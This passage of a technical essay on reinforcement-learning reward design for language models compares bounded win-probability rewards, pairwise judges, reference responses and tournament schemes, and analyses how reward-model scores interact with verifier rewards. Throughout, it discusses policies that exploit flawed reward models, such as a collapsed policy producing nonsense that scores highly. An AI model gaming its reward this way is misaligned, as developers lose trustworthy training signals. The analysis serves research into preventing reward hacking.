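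A bounded reward prevents rare, enormous scores from raising the average much. If a typical response has a win probability of 0.5, producing a certain winner once in a thousand attempts adds at most 0.0005 to the average. But the bound must apply to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues note that an objective that takes the sigmoid of the average reward remains vulnerable, because a few enormous scores can still raise that average. Pairwise-RL avoids this failure because it averages win probabilities.

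Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them, and their measurements suggest that the condition may not hold for real reward models. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a scalar reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. In an exactly normal distribution, about one score in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on random strings of tokens, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the ordinary texts.

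This is the most direct evidence here on whether conventional reward models produce extreme scores, and it counts against the Seed team's explanation. But the texts came from a model that had never trained against Starling, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward whatever its reward model overrates. Each text also began from five random tokens instead of a real request, so the test couldn't show whether scores run higher for some kinds of prompt than for others.

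### From an extreme reward to a large update

When extreme rewards occur, PPO passes them to the policy directly through the advantage and indirectly through the value model. The value model learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the return, which is the total reward from a given token onwards. If it predicts 2 for each of the four stories above, the squared errors are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 81, so the fourth story accounts for more than 99% of the loss.

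If the value model moves its prediction to the new average of 4.1, the advantages of the three ordinary stories fall to between −2 and −2.6, and the policy learns to avoid them although they have not changed. With win probabilities, the average is 0.59 and the same stories have advantages between −0.07 and −0.22. The outlier still distorts the prediction, but no single error can exceed 1.

Xu and colleagues analyse the direct route in the appendix to their Pairwise-RL paper. They estimate how far one update moves the policy, measured as the KL divergence between the policy before and after it. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, this is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each weight. The change in the weights is a step size $\alpha$ times the average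 of advantage times gradient. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the squared length of that average to the mean squared advantage times the trace of $F$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. A second standard inequality contributes another factor of the trace. Together they give

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}[A^2]\;\big(\operatorname{Tr} F\big)^2$$

Because the bound contains the square of the advantage, one extreme response can dominate it. With raw scores and a prediction of 2, the mean squared advantage is 0.09 for the three ordinary stories, and adding the fourth raises it to 20.3, about 226 times as high. With win probabilities and a prediction of 0.5, it rises from 0.0054 to 0.067, about 12 times as high. The benefit of the cap is this smaller relative increase. The drop from 20.3 to 0.067 is less informative, since a developer could get much of it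 by lowering the learning rate.

The bound is a limited explanation of stability. It caps the change, but the actual change could be far smaller in both cases. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it is least reliable when an outlier causes a large one. It also assumes plain gradient steps, but developers mostly use optimisers that rescale each step according to recent gradients. Squaring the advantage removes its sign, so a small bound doesn't show whether the policy moved in a good direction.

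Xu and colleagues also argue that using win probabilities as rewards makes training depend more on prompts where the policy and the reference are closely matched. When a response scores far above the reference, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so raising the lead from 8 to 9 adds 0.0002 to the reward, while raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.23. Once the policy reliably beats the reference on a prompt, its responses earn almost the same reward, the value model can predict that reward, and the advantages shrink. Xu and colleagues think this discourages reward hacking, because the policy gains little by pushing an already high score further.

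The sigmoid is just as flat at the other end. A policy that cuts its deficit from 9 points to 5 has improved a great deal by the reward model's measure, but its reward rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0067. The policy therefore learns least on prompts where it is furthest behind, and a strong reference on a hard prompt can leave it with almost nothing to learn from.

The Seed team also guarded against over-optimisation by discarding prompts whose reward had risen past a threshold during Doubao 1.5 Pro's training. Offline experiments had shown that over-optimising such prompts hurt performance. This filter does not require a change of judge, and it could have contributed to the stability that the team attributes to pairwise scoring.

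### Separating the cap from the comparison

A method called Preference as Reward, or PAR, makes it possible to test some of these ideas without a generative judge. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the same combination as the second *Echo-N1* run: a scalar reward model, a reference response and a sigmoid. With $M$ reference responses, the reward is

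$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

The references are samples from the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues use ten per prompt by default, although one reference worked about as well.

They chose this formula on two principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make the value model hard to train. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found low rewards safer to optimise than high ones. The sigmoid fits both. When training starts, the policy is identical to the model that wrote the references, so the leads are around zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

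In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. They varied the reward but kept the starting model the same. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy with the starting model on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a general instruction-following benchmark. The win rates below are length-controlled, meaning they are corrected for the effect of response length on the verdict. In the formulas, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

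| Reward | Formula | Limits | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | $r$ | none | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised score | $(r-\mu)/s$ | none | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Clipped score | $r$, held between $\mu-s$ and $\mu+s$ | both, moving | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(0.85)})$ | upper only | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | both, moving | 67.0% | 1,159 |
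| PAR | average of $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | both, fixed | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The log-sigmoid method compares the response's score with a high reference score, the 85th percentile of a distribution fitted to the reference scores. The starting model's responses had an average length of 899, and its win rate is 50% by definition. Raw rewards and clipped rewards both ruined the policy, even though clipping prevents a reward from being extreme compared with recent ones.

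The way Fu and colleagues clipped the scores suggests several reasons. The limits follow the running mean, so if the policy learns to inflate its scores, the ceiling rises with the mean. Clipping also discards information, because every response above the ceiling gets the same reward. If the scores are normally distributed, about a third of them lie outside the limits. Without a reference, clipping also leaves prompts on different scales. On a prompt where even weak responses score highly, all the responses may hit the ceiling, and the policy can't learn which was best.

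Capping the raw score at a constant, such as 5, worked better. Fu and colleagues found that the policy then exploited the reward model less, and that lower caps helped more. Increasing the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the reward model's scores while raising the win rate.

That last result suggests that the more successful methods may have done well partly because they kept the policy closer to its starting point, which has little to do with outliers. Min-max scaling did nearly as well as PAR even though, like clipping, it has moving limits and no reference. The KL coefficient was 0.005 throughout, so dividing every score by a range of, say, 10 points had the same effect on the objective as keeping the scores and multiplying the KL penalty by 10. PAR also compresses the scores, since the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. Clipping leaves the slope at 1 between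 its limits, and standardising only divides it by the standard deviation.

The bound on policy change explains little about these results. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO normalises the advantages within each batch, so their mean square is 1 whether the rewards are raw or capped, and it also clips large gradients. The raw-reward run collapsed despite both precautions, so the size of the updates can't have been the whole problem. An inaccurate value model, a weak KL penalty and credit given to the wrong responses remain possible causes.

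Applying the sigmoid to the raw score gave much worse results than PAR with a single reference, which subtracts a reference score first, even though both rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a typical raw score is 4, its sigmoid is 0.98 and the slope there is only 0.018, so the policy starts where it can learn very little. Subtracting the reference score moves the starting point to the steep part of the curve and also removes shifts in score between prompts. A run that subtracted the same constant from every score would separate these two effects, because it would move the starting point without aligning the prompts.

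The other comparison used a sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right and three times as steep. It has the same upper and lower limits as PAR but is almost flat at 0 and rises abruptly around 3. The policy improved slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model. A reward with limits therefore also has to rise where the policy's responses currently score and level off before the reward model's scores become unreliable.

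### What the theory and the results establish

Fu and colleagues support PAR with a theorem about the variance of the return, which they connect to the steadier value-model loss in their training curves. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Their runs used a discount of 0.999, which gives a bound of one million. This bound is too large to be a practical guarantee for a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't apply at the usual discount of 1.

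A simpler argument gives a much better bound. The judge's reward arrives once, at the end of the response, and stays between 0 and 1 at every discount up to 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. The return also includes KL penalties on individual tokens, which a cap on the judge's reward doesn't limit. If the total of these penalties has a standard deviation of $s_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the standard deviation of the whole return is at most $0.5 + s_{\mathrm{KL}}$. With a raw score, there is no guaranteed bound on the judge's part of the variance.

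The win rates come from the end of one pass through the data, when the raw-reward run had already collapsed, so the contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% reflects how well each reward prevented collapse, not the quality of the best policy each could produce. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint. Its main practical advantage is giving developers more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates. In a second pass through the data, win rates fell under min-max scaling but stayed fairly steady under PAR.

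PAR's benefit also depends on the model. In PPO runs on another dataset, raw rewards led to collapse with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not with Qwen3-4B-Base, which improved gradually with or without PAR. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise. Still, PAR prevented several collapses using only the scores a conventional reward model gave each response separately. If fewer outliers explain the stability of Seed1.5-Thinking, a scalar reward model with a reference and a sigmoid might have provided much of that stability.

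### A capped mistake is still a mistake

The main objection to the outlier explanation is that limiting a wrong reward doesn't correct it. Fu and colleagues print a response from the raw-reward run to a request for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace and defence. It strings together phrases about "celestial gardens" and "holographic compass landmarks". If a reward model scored such a response 9 points above the reference and a useful set of slides 3 points above it, their win probabilities would be 0.9999 and 0.95. The nonsense would lose most of its advantage over the useful slides, but training would still favour it.

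Mistakes of this kind begin well inside the normal range of scores. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's win probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts and found that the two agreed well only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Above that level, a higher score was a poor guide to quality. PAR helps because it leaves only 0.2 of reward to gain beyond that point, whereas a raw score could keep rising.

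The same pattern appeared when they trained Gemma2-2B with A2C, a method that also uses a value model but lacks PPO's clip. The average raw score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, and training collapsed only afterwards. A one-point increase would hardly stand out in a histogram of scores. This is compatible with a theoretical analysis by Kwa and colleagues, in which light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of true quality. They think this independence probably fails in practice. Optimizing a policy toward high errors may lead it to responses that are bad in other ways, and reward hacking can then occur without any heavy tail.

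A cap can also discard correct information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose reward has upper and lower limits. Once a gain or loss reaches a limit, making it larger doesn't change the reward, although very large gains and losses may decide whether the program makes money. In creative writing, a reward model might correctly put one story 5 points ahead of the reference and another 9 points ahead. The win probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9999, so the policy gets almost no extra reward for writing the better story.

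The sigmoid can also change which policy is best. Suppose one policy's stories always lead the reference by 3 points, while another's lead by 9 half the time and match the reference the other half. The second policy has the higher average score (4.5 against 3), but the first has the higher average win probability (0.95 against 0.75). Win probability therefore favours a policy that is reliably better than the reference over one that is sometimes much better. Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order holds for picking the best of several finished responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the rewards.

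Correcting a wrong verdict requires a judge that ranks responses more accurately. Xu and colleagues' pairwise judge agreed with human choices more often than a scalar reward model did, by 3.7 percentage points on familiar pairs and 3.5 on unfamiliar ones. The two were about equal on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Reading both responses together may therefore remove some overrated responses that a sigmoid would leave in place, but the judge still disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

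## Choosing the response to compare against

The win probability of a response depends as much on the reference as on the response itself. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a story of strength 3 has a win probability of 0.88 against a reference of strength 1, 0.50 against one of strength 3, and 0.12 against one of strength 5. Developers who use a pairwise judge therefore have to decide what to compare each response against. They can use a response that the starting model wrote before training, use a random response from the group the policy has just written, or compare every response in the group with every other.

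### A fixed reference from the starting model

Xu and colleagues had the model that reinforcement learning starts from write several responses to each prompt, and used the one that a scalar reward model scored highest as the reference. They call this reference the "ground truth", though no person wrote or checked it. They thought human-written references would be ideal but too hard to scale. They also expect the judge to be more robust when the reference resembles what the policy writes.

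They then varied the number of responses, using a small in-house model and an internal test of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge, language and instruction following.

| Reference | Overall | Reasoning | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| One random response | 39.2 | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.8 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 38.4 |
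| Best of 10 | 41.1 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 | 40.4 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 39.8 |

The overall score rises as the reference is chosen from more responses, up to 30, and then falls slightly. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the scalar reward model that picks the reference, because its highest score is more likely to be a mistake when it chooses from more responses. The overrated responses that pairwise judging was meant to guard against can therefore be chosen as references. But the fall is only half a point, and with one result per setting, it could be chance. Between 30 and 50 responses, reasoning drops by 3.4 points, while mathematics and instruction following improve by about 1 point each.

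Surprisingly, the worst of five responses made a better reference than one random response. Xu and colleagues explain this by separating a reference's quality from its stability. A high-quality reference gives the policy room to go from worse than the reference to better than it. A single random response may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, whereas stable references are about equally good on every prompt, so a given win probability means much the same thing across prompts.

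Simple statistics support this explanation. Suppose the scores of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five scores has a standard deviation of only 0.67, because an unusually good response is hardly ever the worst of five. The standard deviation is also 0.67 for the highest of five scores, and about 0.50 for the highest of 30. Choosing the best of more responses therefore raises both quality and stability, which makes most rows of the table hard to interpret.

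The two references taken from five responses should be about equally stable, so the 0.6-point difference between them would be the effect of quality. The worst of five beat the random response by 0.9 points despite its lower quality, which suggests that stability matters at least as much as quality. Both differences are small enough to need confirming with repeated runs.

Xu and colleagues also measured both properties with their pairwise judge. For each prompt, the judge compared the reference with one new response from the starting model. A low average win rate for the new responses indicated good references, and low variance across prompts indicated stable ones. Policies did worse when the references were worse or less stable. However, the same judge supplied the rewards, so a reference that it overrates would count as good.

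### Showing the reference to the value model

A reference also complicates PPO, because the value model has to predict a reward that depends on a text that isn't in the policy's input. Suppose a draft has a win probability of 0.9 against a weak reference and 0.3 against a strong one. If a value model that reads only the prompt and the draft predicts the average, 0.6, the draft gets an advantage of 0.3 with the weak reference and −0.3 with the strong one. Because each prompt's reference is fixed, the value model could in principle learn how strong it is, but it would have to train on the same prompt many times.

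Xu and colleagues therefore tried placing the reference in the value model's input, between the prompt and the policy's response. This scored higher on five of the six parts of their test, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8) and coding (18.9 against 15.8), but slightly lower on instruction following (38.0 against 38.4).

Giving the value model the reference doesn't make its prediction a biased baseline, because the reference existed before the policy wrote anything. The policy can't tailor its response to a reference it hasn't seen, but the value model can still estimate how much of the reward is due to the reference. The earlier worry that a value model with more information than the policy would push the policy in the wrong direction therefore seems overstated.

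The experiment doesn't isolate this benefit, because the value model in the run without the reference also learned from less accurate rewards, produced by the scalar imitation of the pairwise judge. The printed equations also leave unclear whether the reference's score was subtracted from the value model's target. Without the subtraction, the value model would have predicted a score with no fixed level, while the policy received win probabilities as rewards. A cleaner test would train both value models on the pairwise judge's rewards and change only their inputs.

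If the reward model compares all the responses in a GRPO group against the same reference, a strong reference lowers all their rewards. Subtracting the group mean removes most of this effect without a value model, but it can't restore differences between responses that the reference has made too small to measure.

### References that are too strong or too weak

Three stories with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 have win probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 against a reference of strength 2. Against a reference of strength 8, the probabilities are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.007, and against one of strength −4, they are 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. With either extreme reference, PPO has almost no difference between the stories to learn from, and a judge that reports only wins and losses would probably give all three the same verdict.

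GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales these tiny differences back up. The stories' advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 against the well-matched reference and −1.00, −0.36 and 1.37 against the strong one. The two sets are similar in size, but the second depends on the judge being accurate to the third decimal place. Adding 0.005 to the middle story's win probability would put it ahead of the best story.

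*Pref-GRPO* (2025), which applies pairwise rewards to image generation, describes the same amplification in scalar reward models and calls the result an "illusory advantage". To fix this, it replaces scores with win rates. But a win probability against a badly matched reference can have the same defect, as the three stories show.

Evidence from evaluation suggests how much information a poorly matched reference can lose. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used language-model judges to compare 22 models on 750 prompts, with each model in turn as the reference. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others ranked. With o3 as the reference, two other models received different verdicts only 45% of the time, compared with 61% for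 o3 Mini, the most informative reference.

Rankings that used o3 as the reference also agreed less with the ranking from all pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Weak models were poor references too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 finished models rather than training one. Responses from a single policy usually differ less than responses from 22 models, so a reference much stronger or weaker than the policy would probably separate them even less well.

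This seems to conflict with Pairwise-RL's success with the best of 30. By the scalar reward model's ranking, a new response from the starting model would beat that reference only once in 31 attempts. But the policy improves during training, so it can catch up with a strong reference and may become much better than one that starts as an even match. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues considered using one of the best responses from the previous round as the reference, but rejected the idea because the policy would soon surpass that response.

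### A random response from the same group

Their alternative is Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, or BRPO. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, the algorithm picks one at random as the reference, and the judge compares every response in the group with it. If $S_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ its score for the reference in the same comparison, the reward is

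$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

BRPO uses this reward directly as the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. The reference improves along with the policy. Every reward has the same size, so no single score can dominate an update.

An outlier can still harm training if it is chosen as the reference, because it can determine the sign of all 16 rewards. With a scalar reward model, it would have been only one extreme score in the group. If the reference is unusually strong, nearly all the other responses lose, and training makes nearly everything the policy wrote less likely, including the good responses. A very weak reference has the opposite effect. A reference that the judge badly overrates for some superficial feature is as harmful as one that really is strong.

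Jia and colleagues recognised this danger and remove prompts with lopsided results. They drop a prompt from the batch if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

In a group of 16, this removes every prompt with at least 13 results of the same sign. A prompt with 12 losses and 4 wins stays in, with an average advantage of −0.5.

The filter tends to keep prompts on which the judge can't tell the responses apart, a drawback that *Writing-Zero* doesn't discuss. Suppose the judge ranks all 16 responses consistently and without ties. The random reference is then equally likely to hold any rank, and the filter removes the prompt if the reference is among the best four or the worst three, which happens 7 times in 16, or 44% of the time. If the judge instead picked the winner of each comparison at random, the results would usually be balanced and the filter would remove only about 2%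 of prompts.

The paper also claims that the advantages have an expected value of zero, because two random responses from the same policy are equally likely to beat each other. This is why BRPO does not normalise them. But the formula counts a tie as a loss, and the reference is one of the 16 responses, so it gets −1 if the judge scores it equally against itself. Even if the other 15 average zero, the group then averages −1/16, or −0.0625. If 10% of the other comparisons are ties, the average falls to −0.16.

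Without ties, the filter happens to correct this. If the ranking is consistent, the filter keeps the groups with 4 to 12 wins. That range is symmetrical around 8, so the average advantage of the remaining groups is zero. A small constant offset would do little harm anyway, because it works like a change of baseline.

Ties and split votes are a bigger problem because they affect some responses more than others. Jia and colleagues also tested a version in which a response has to win two votes out of two. If the judge is guessing between two similar responses, each wins both votes only a quarter of the time, and the average reward is −0.5. Responses close to the reference in quality therefore lose more often than they should. They leave open whether a split vote should earn 0 instead.

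BRPO's references improve with the policy, so its average reward stays near zero however good the policy becomes. Developers therefore can't use the average reward to track progress, which they could do with a fixed reference. Jia and colleagues trained a separate scalar reward model for that purpose.

### Comparing every response with every other

The most thorough method uses the whole group as the reference. The reward of each response is its average win probability against the other $N-1$:

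$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

Comparing each response with every other response in its group greatly reduces the influence of an unusual reference. In a group of 16, one unbeatable response accounts for only a fifteenth of every other response's reward. The method also separates responses that would score the same against a single reference, such as two stories that both beat it easily.

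The drawback of comparing all pairs is that it takes more comparisons. With one reference, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $N$, the number of responses per prompt, but with all pairs it is $N(N-1)/2$, which grows with the square. StepFun uses a fixed reference and samples 512 prompts with 8 responses each for its human-preference tasks, which makes 4,096 comparisons per round of generation at one judgement per comparison. All pairs would take 14,336, and judging each pair in both orders would double that.

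*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares the options directly. The policy, a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 1,000 real user requests and wrote a group of 8 responses to each. A copy of the same model, without further training, judged each response on a scale from 0 to 10. It scored responses one at a time, in pairs with a random response from the group (the pivot), in all possible pairs, or in all possible sets of three. A response's reward was the average of its scores.

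The table gives the resulting policies' win rates in percent. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates appear with and without length correction. For the two parts of ArenaHard 2.0, a benchmark of harder requests, brackets show the paper's reported uncertainty range.

| Judging | Judgements for $n$ responses | AlpacaEval, corrected / uncorrected | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
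| Before training | none | 37.5 / 39.2 | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) | 6.9 (5.9–8.0) |
| One at a time | $n$ | 40.1 / 46.2 | 5.3 (4.6–6.1) | 12.4 (10.8–13.8) |
| Pairs with a pivot | $2n$ | 41.0 / 42.8 | 6.3 (5.5–7.1) | 13.9 (12.6–15.1) |
| All pairs | $n(n-1)/2$ | 43.9 / 49.2 | 8.5 (7.7–9.3) | 14.7 (13.3–16.5) |
| All groups of three | $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ | 42.0 / 48.1 | 10.1 (9.2–11.1) | 13.1 (11.7–14.9) |

For 8 responses, the paper's formulas give 8, 16, 28 and 56 judgements. However, in its description of the method, the judge reads each pair in both orders, which would make 14 judgements with a pivot and 56 for all pairs.

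On hard prompts, training with all pairs clearly beat training with a pivot, which did no better than the untrained model. In creative writing, the ranges of all four trained policies overlap. The policy trained with a pivot gained 7.0 points there, compared with 7.8 for all pairs, and needed only a quarter of the judgements. A single random reference may therefore be good enough for creative writing.

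These results don't show that comparison caused the improvement. The reward for a response judged in all pairs is the average of 14 scores, while a response judged alone gets only one score. Averaging 14 noisy scores makes a reward more reliable even without comparison. Scoring each response alone 14 times and averaging the scores would have separated the effect of comparison from the effect of averaging.

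Other developers have looked for a compromise between comparing every response with one reference and comparing all pairs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train agents for open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, where the judge reads each agent's reasoning and use of tools as well as its answer. One of their methods compares each response with a single reference, which the policy writes by always choosing the most likely token. They found that this measures how far a response beats the reference but blurs small differences between the other responses. They also criticise BRPO's rewards of 1 and −1 as too coarse.

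Zhang and colleagues prefer to use those comparisons only to seed a knockout tournament, so that the strongest responses don't meet in the first round. For 16 responses, the seeding and the knockout take 15 comparisons each, for a total of 30, while comparing all pairs takes 120. They report that the resulting advantages are almost as accurate as those from all pairs.

*ArenaRL*'s successor, *ArenaFlow* (2026), turns the tournament ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last, and then applies group normalisation. This makes outlier rewards impossible. In a group of 8, the winner always gets an advantage of 1.53, whether it was far better than the others or barely distinguishable from them. Zhang and colleagues object to scalar scores because normalisation amplifies noise when all the responses are similar. Normalising ranks also amplifies this noise, so the method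 works only if the judge ranks similar responses more reliably than it scores them.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) instead compares each new response with the best, median and worst so far. The number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the number of responses, and an unusually strong or weak reference response determines the result of only one of the three comparisons.

### Preferences that form a cycle

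Ranking responses by comparing each one to a single reference assumes that preferences are transitive, so that a response that beats the reference should also beat one that loses to it. But a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A is the reference, C wins and B loses, so training favours C over B even though the judge prefers B in a direct comparison. If the judge compares all three pairs, each response has one win and one loss, so none gets an advantage.

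Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often LLM judges' preferences violate transitivity. They had two OpenAI models judge responses to AlpacaEval prompts from sets of three language models, averaging over both orders of each pair. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23% of prompts regardless of the gap. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance by this measure.

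Preferences can also be inconsistent in strength without forming a cycle. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with the same probability, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C with probability 0.84. A judge that gives A only 0.55 against C still ranks A first, but A's reward depends on which response serves as the reference. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, but the ranking of the models still changed with the reference. Using all pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%.

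That kind of averaging helps less in reinforcement learning, where each prompt produces its own update. The responses in a group also come from the same policy, so they are likely to be similar, and GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent on similar responses.

*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts it as a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. This need not be an error, since two differences too small for the judge to detect can add up to one it can detect. It still matters for BRPO, where a tie with the reference counts as a loss. With B as the reference, A and C would both get −1, even if the judge clearly preferred A to C.

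How often cycles occur depends heavily on the judge. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that cycle frequency differed widely between language models and between the aspects of quality they judged. Judges with fewer cycles received higher reliability estimates from the paper's statistical model, with a correlation of 0.90. A developer can therefore test a judge for cycles on a sample of the policy's responses, without human labels, before relying on a single reference.

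## Why reward-model scores conflict with verifier scores in mixed training

A good reference keeps the rewards for one task informative. In mixed training, those rewards appear in the same batch as rewards from a verifier, and *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that the pairwise judge reduces conflicts between the two. "Conflict" can mean three things here, and a bounded reward directly addresses only one of them.

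### Three sources of conflict

Suppose half the prompts in a batch are maths problems and half are requests for stories. Let $g_M$ and $g_W$ be the averages of advantage times gradient over the maths and writing responses. The policy then moves in the direction

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_M + g_W)$$

The rewards conflict in scale if one task's rewards vary much more than the other's, which makes that task's term much longer. A developer can correct this by rescaling, since halving every writing advantage halves $g_W$.

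The tasks conflict in direction if a change in the weights that improves stories makes the maths worse. The angle between $g_M$ and $g_W$ measures this conflict. Multiplying either set of advantages by a positive number doesn't change the angle.

The tasks can also differ in difficulty and in how easily the policy can exploit their rewards. Once the policy solves most of the maths problems, it learns little more from them, while a flawed writing judge may keep rewarding the same empty flourish. The balance between the tasks then shifts during training, even if it was right at the start.

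*CARE-RL* (2026) similarly distinguishes unreliable rewards on non-verifiable tasks from the loss of skill in one domain while the policy trains on another. It addresses the first problem with a generative reward model that adapts its evaluation procedure to the prompt, and the second by weakening the parts of an update that conflict with domains the policy has already learned. The Seed team also names difficulty gaps and reward hacking as causes of interference between domains, but separately from its discussion of outlier scores.

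### How a wide spread of scores outweighs the verifier

Suppose the policy solves half the maths problems, so the verifier's rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Suppose also that a scalar reward model's scores for the stories have a standard deviation of 3 and a variance of 9. The two tasks may also have different average rewards, but a value model can easily learn that difference from the prompt. This leaves the variance within each task, and writing contributes 9 of the total 9.25, or 97%.

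If the developers instead use win probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, writing contributes 0.04 of the total variance of 0.29, or 14%. The stories now have much less influence than the maths problems. Bounding the reward has replaced the original imbalance with a smaller one in the opposite direction.

Normalising advantages across the batch, as many PPO implementations do, doesn't change these shares, because it divides both tasks' advantages by the same number. With raw scores, the divisor is about 2.15, so the difference between a right and a wrong maths answer shrinks from 1 to 0.47. With win probabilities, the divisor is about 0.38, so the difference grows to 2.63. A wide spread of writing scores can therefore weaken the verifier's signal even when no single update is unusually large.

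The spread of the rewards affects the policy's direction even if the two tasks don't oppose each other. Assume that the maths and writing gradients, $g_M$ and $g_W$, are at right angles and that their lengths are proportional to the standard deviations of the rewards. If gradient clipping holds the step to a fixed length, the part of the step that helps with maths is only 16% as long as it would be in a maths-only batch. With win probabilities, it is 93% as long, and the part that helps with writing is 37% as long as it would be in a writing-only batch.

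Response length matters too. The Seed team averages the policy loss over tokens instead of responses, so a maths answer of 10,000 tokens counts ten times as much as a story of 1,000. With those lengths, writing would account for 78% of the squared advantages under raw scores but less than 2% under win probabilities. The lengths may be closer in practice, since a reasoning model also produces a long chain of thought before it writes a story.

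The balance also changes as the policy improves. If the pass rate on the maths problems rises from 50% to 95%, the variance of the verifier scores falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. If the standard deviation of the writing rewards stays at 0.2, their share of the total variance rises from 14% to 46%. A fixed scale for the writing rewards therefore can't keep the two tasks in balance throughout training.

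Win probabilities and typical verifier rewards both range from 0 to 1, but their distributions differ in shape. The verifier returns only 0 or 1, while a judge comparing two similar stories will often return something like 0.45 or 0.6. The judge could match the verifier's standard deviation of 0.5 only by returning 0 or 1 every time and favouring the policy's response in half the comparisons. The rewards of 1 and −1 in *Writing-Zero* have a distribution closer in shape to the verifier's, though their standard deviation can be twice as large.

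Changing the verifier can also make the two kinds of score more alike. In ByteDance Seed's *StructVRM* (2025), a method for training a model that reads images as well as text, a verifier marks each part of a question separately and the reward is the average. Three right answers out of four earn 0.75, where an all-or-nothing verifier would give 0. Removing this verifier lowered the score on a science benchmark from 79.2 to 76.7. This suggests that the verifier helped, but not that graded rewards fit better with a writing judge.

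One of the Seed team's filters may have made the difference in scale larger. The team had a fine-tuned model write several responses to each non-verifiable prompt, scored them with a reward model, and dropped the prompts whose scores varied little. Such prompts offer little to learn, but dropping them means that a scalar reward model would have spread its scores more widely on the remaining prompts than on the original set.

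### What experiments on mixed training have measured

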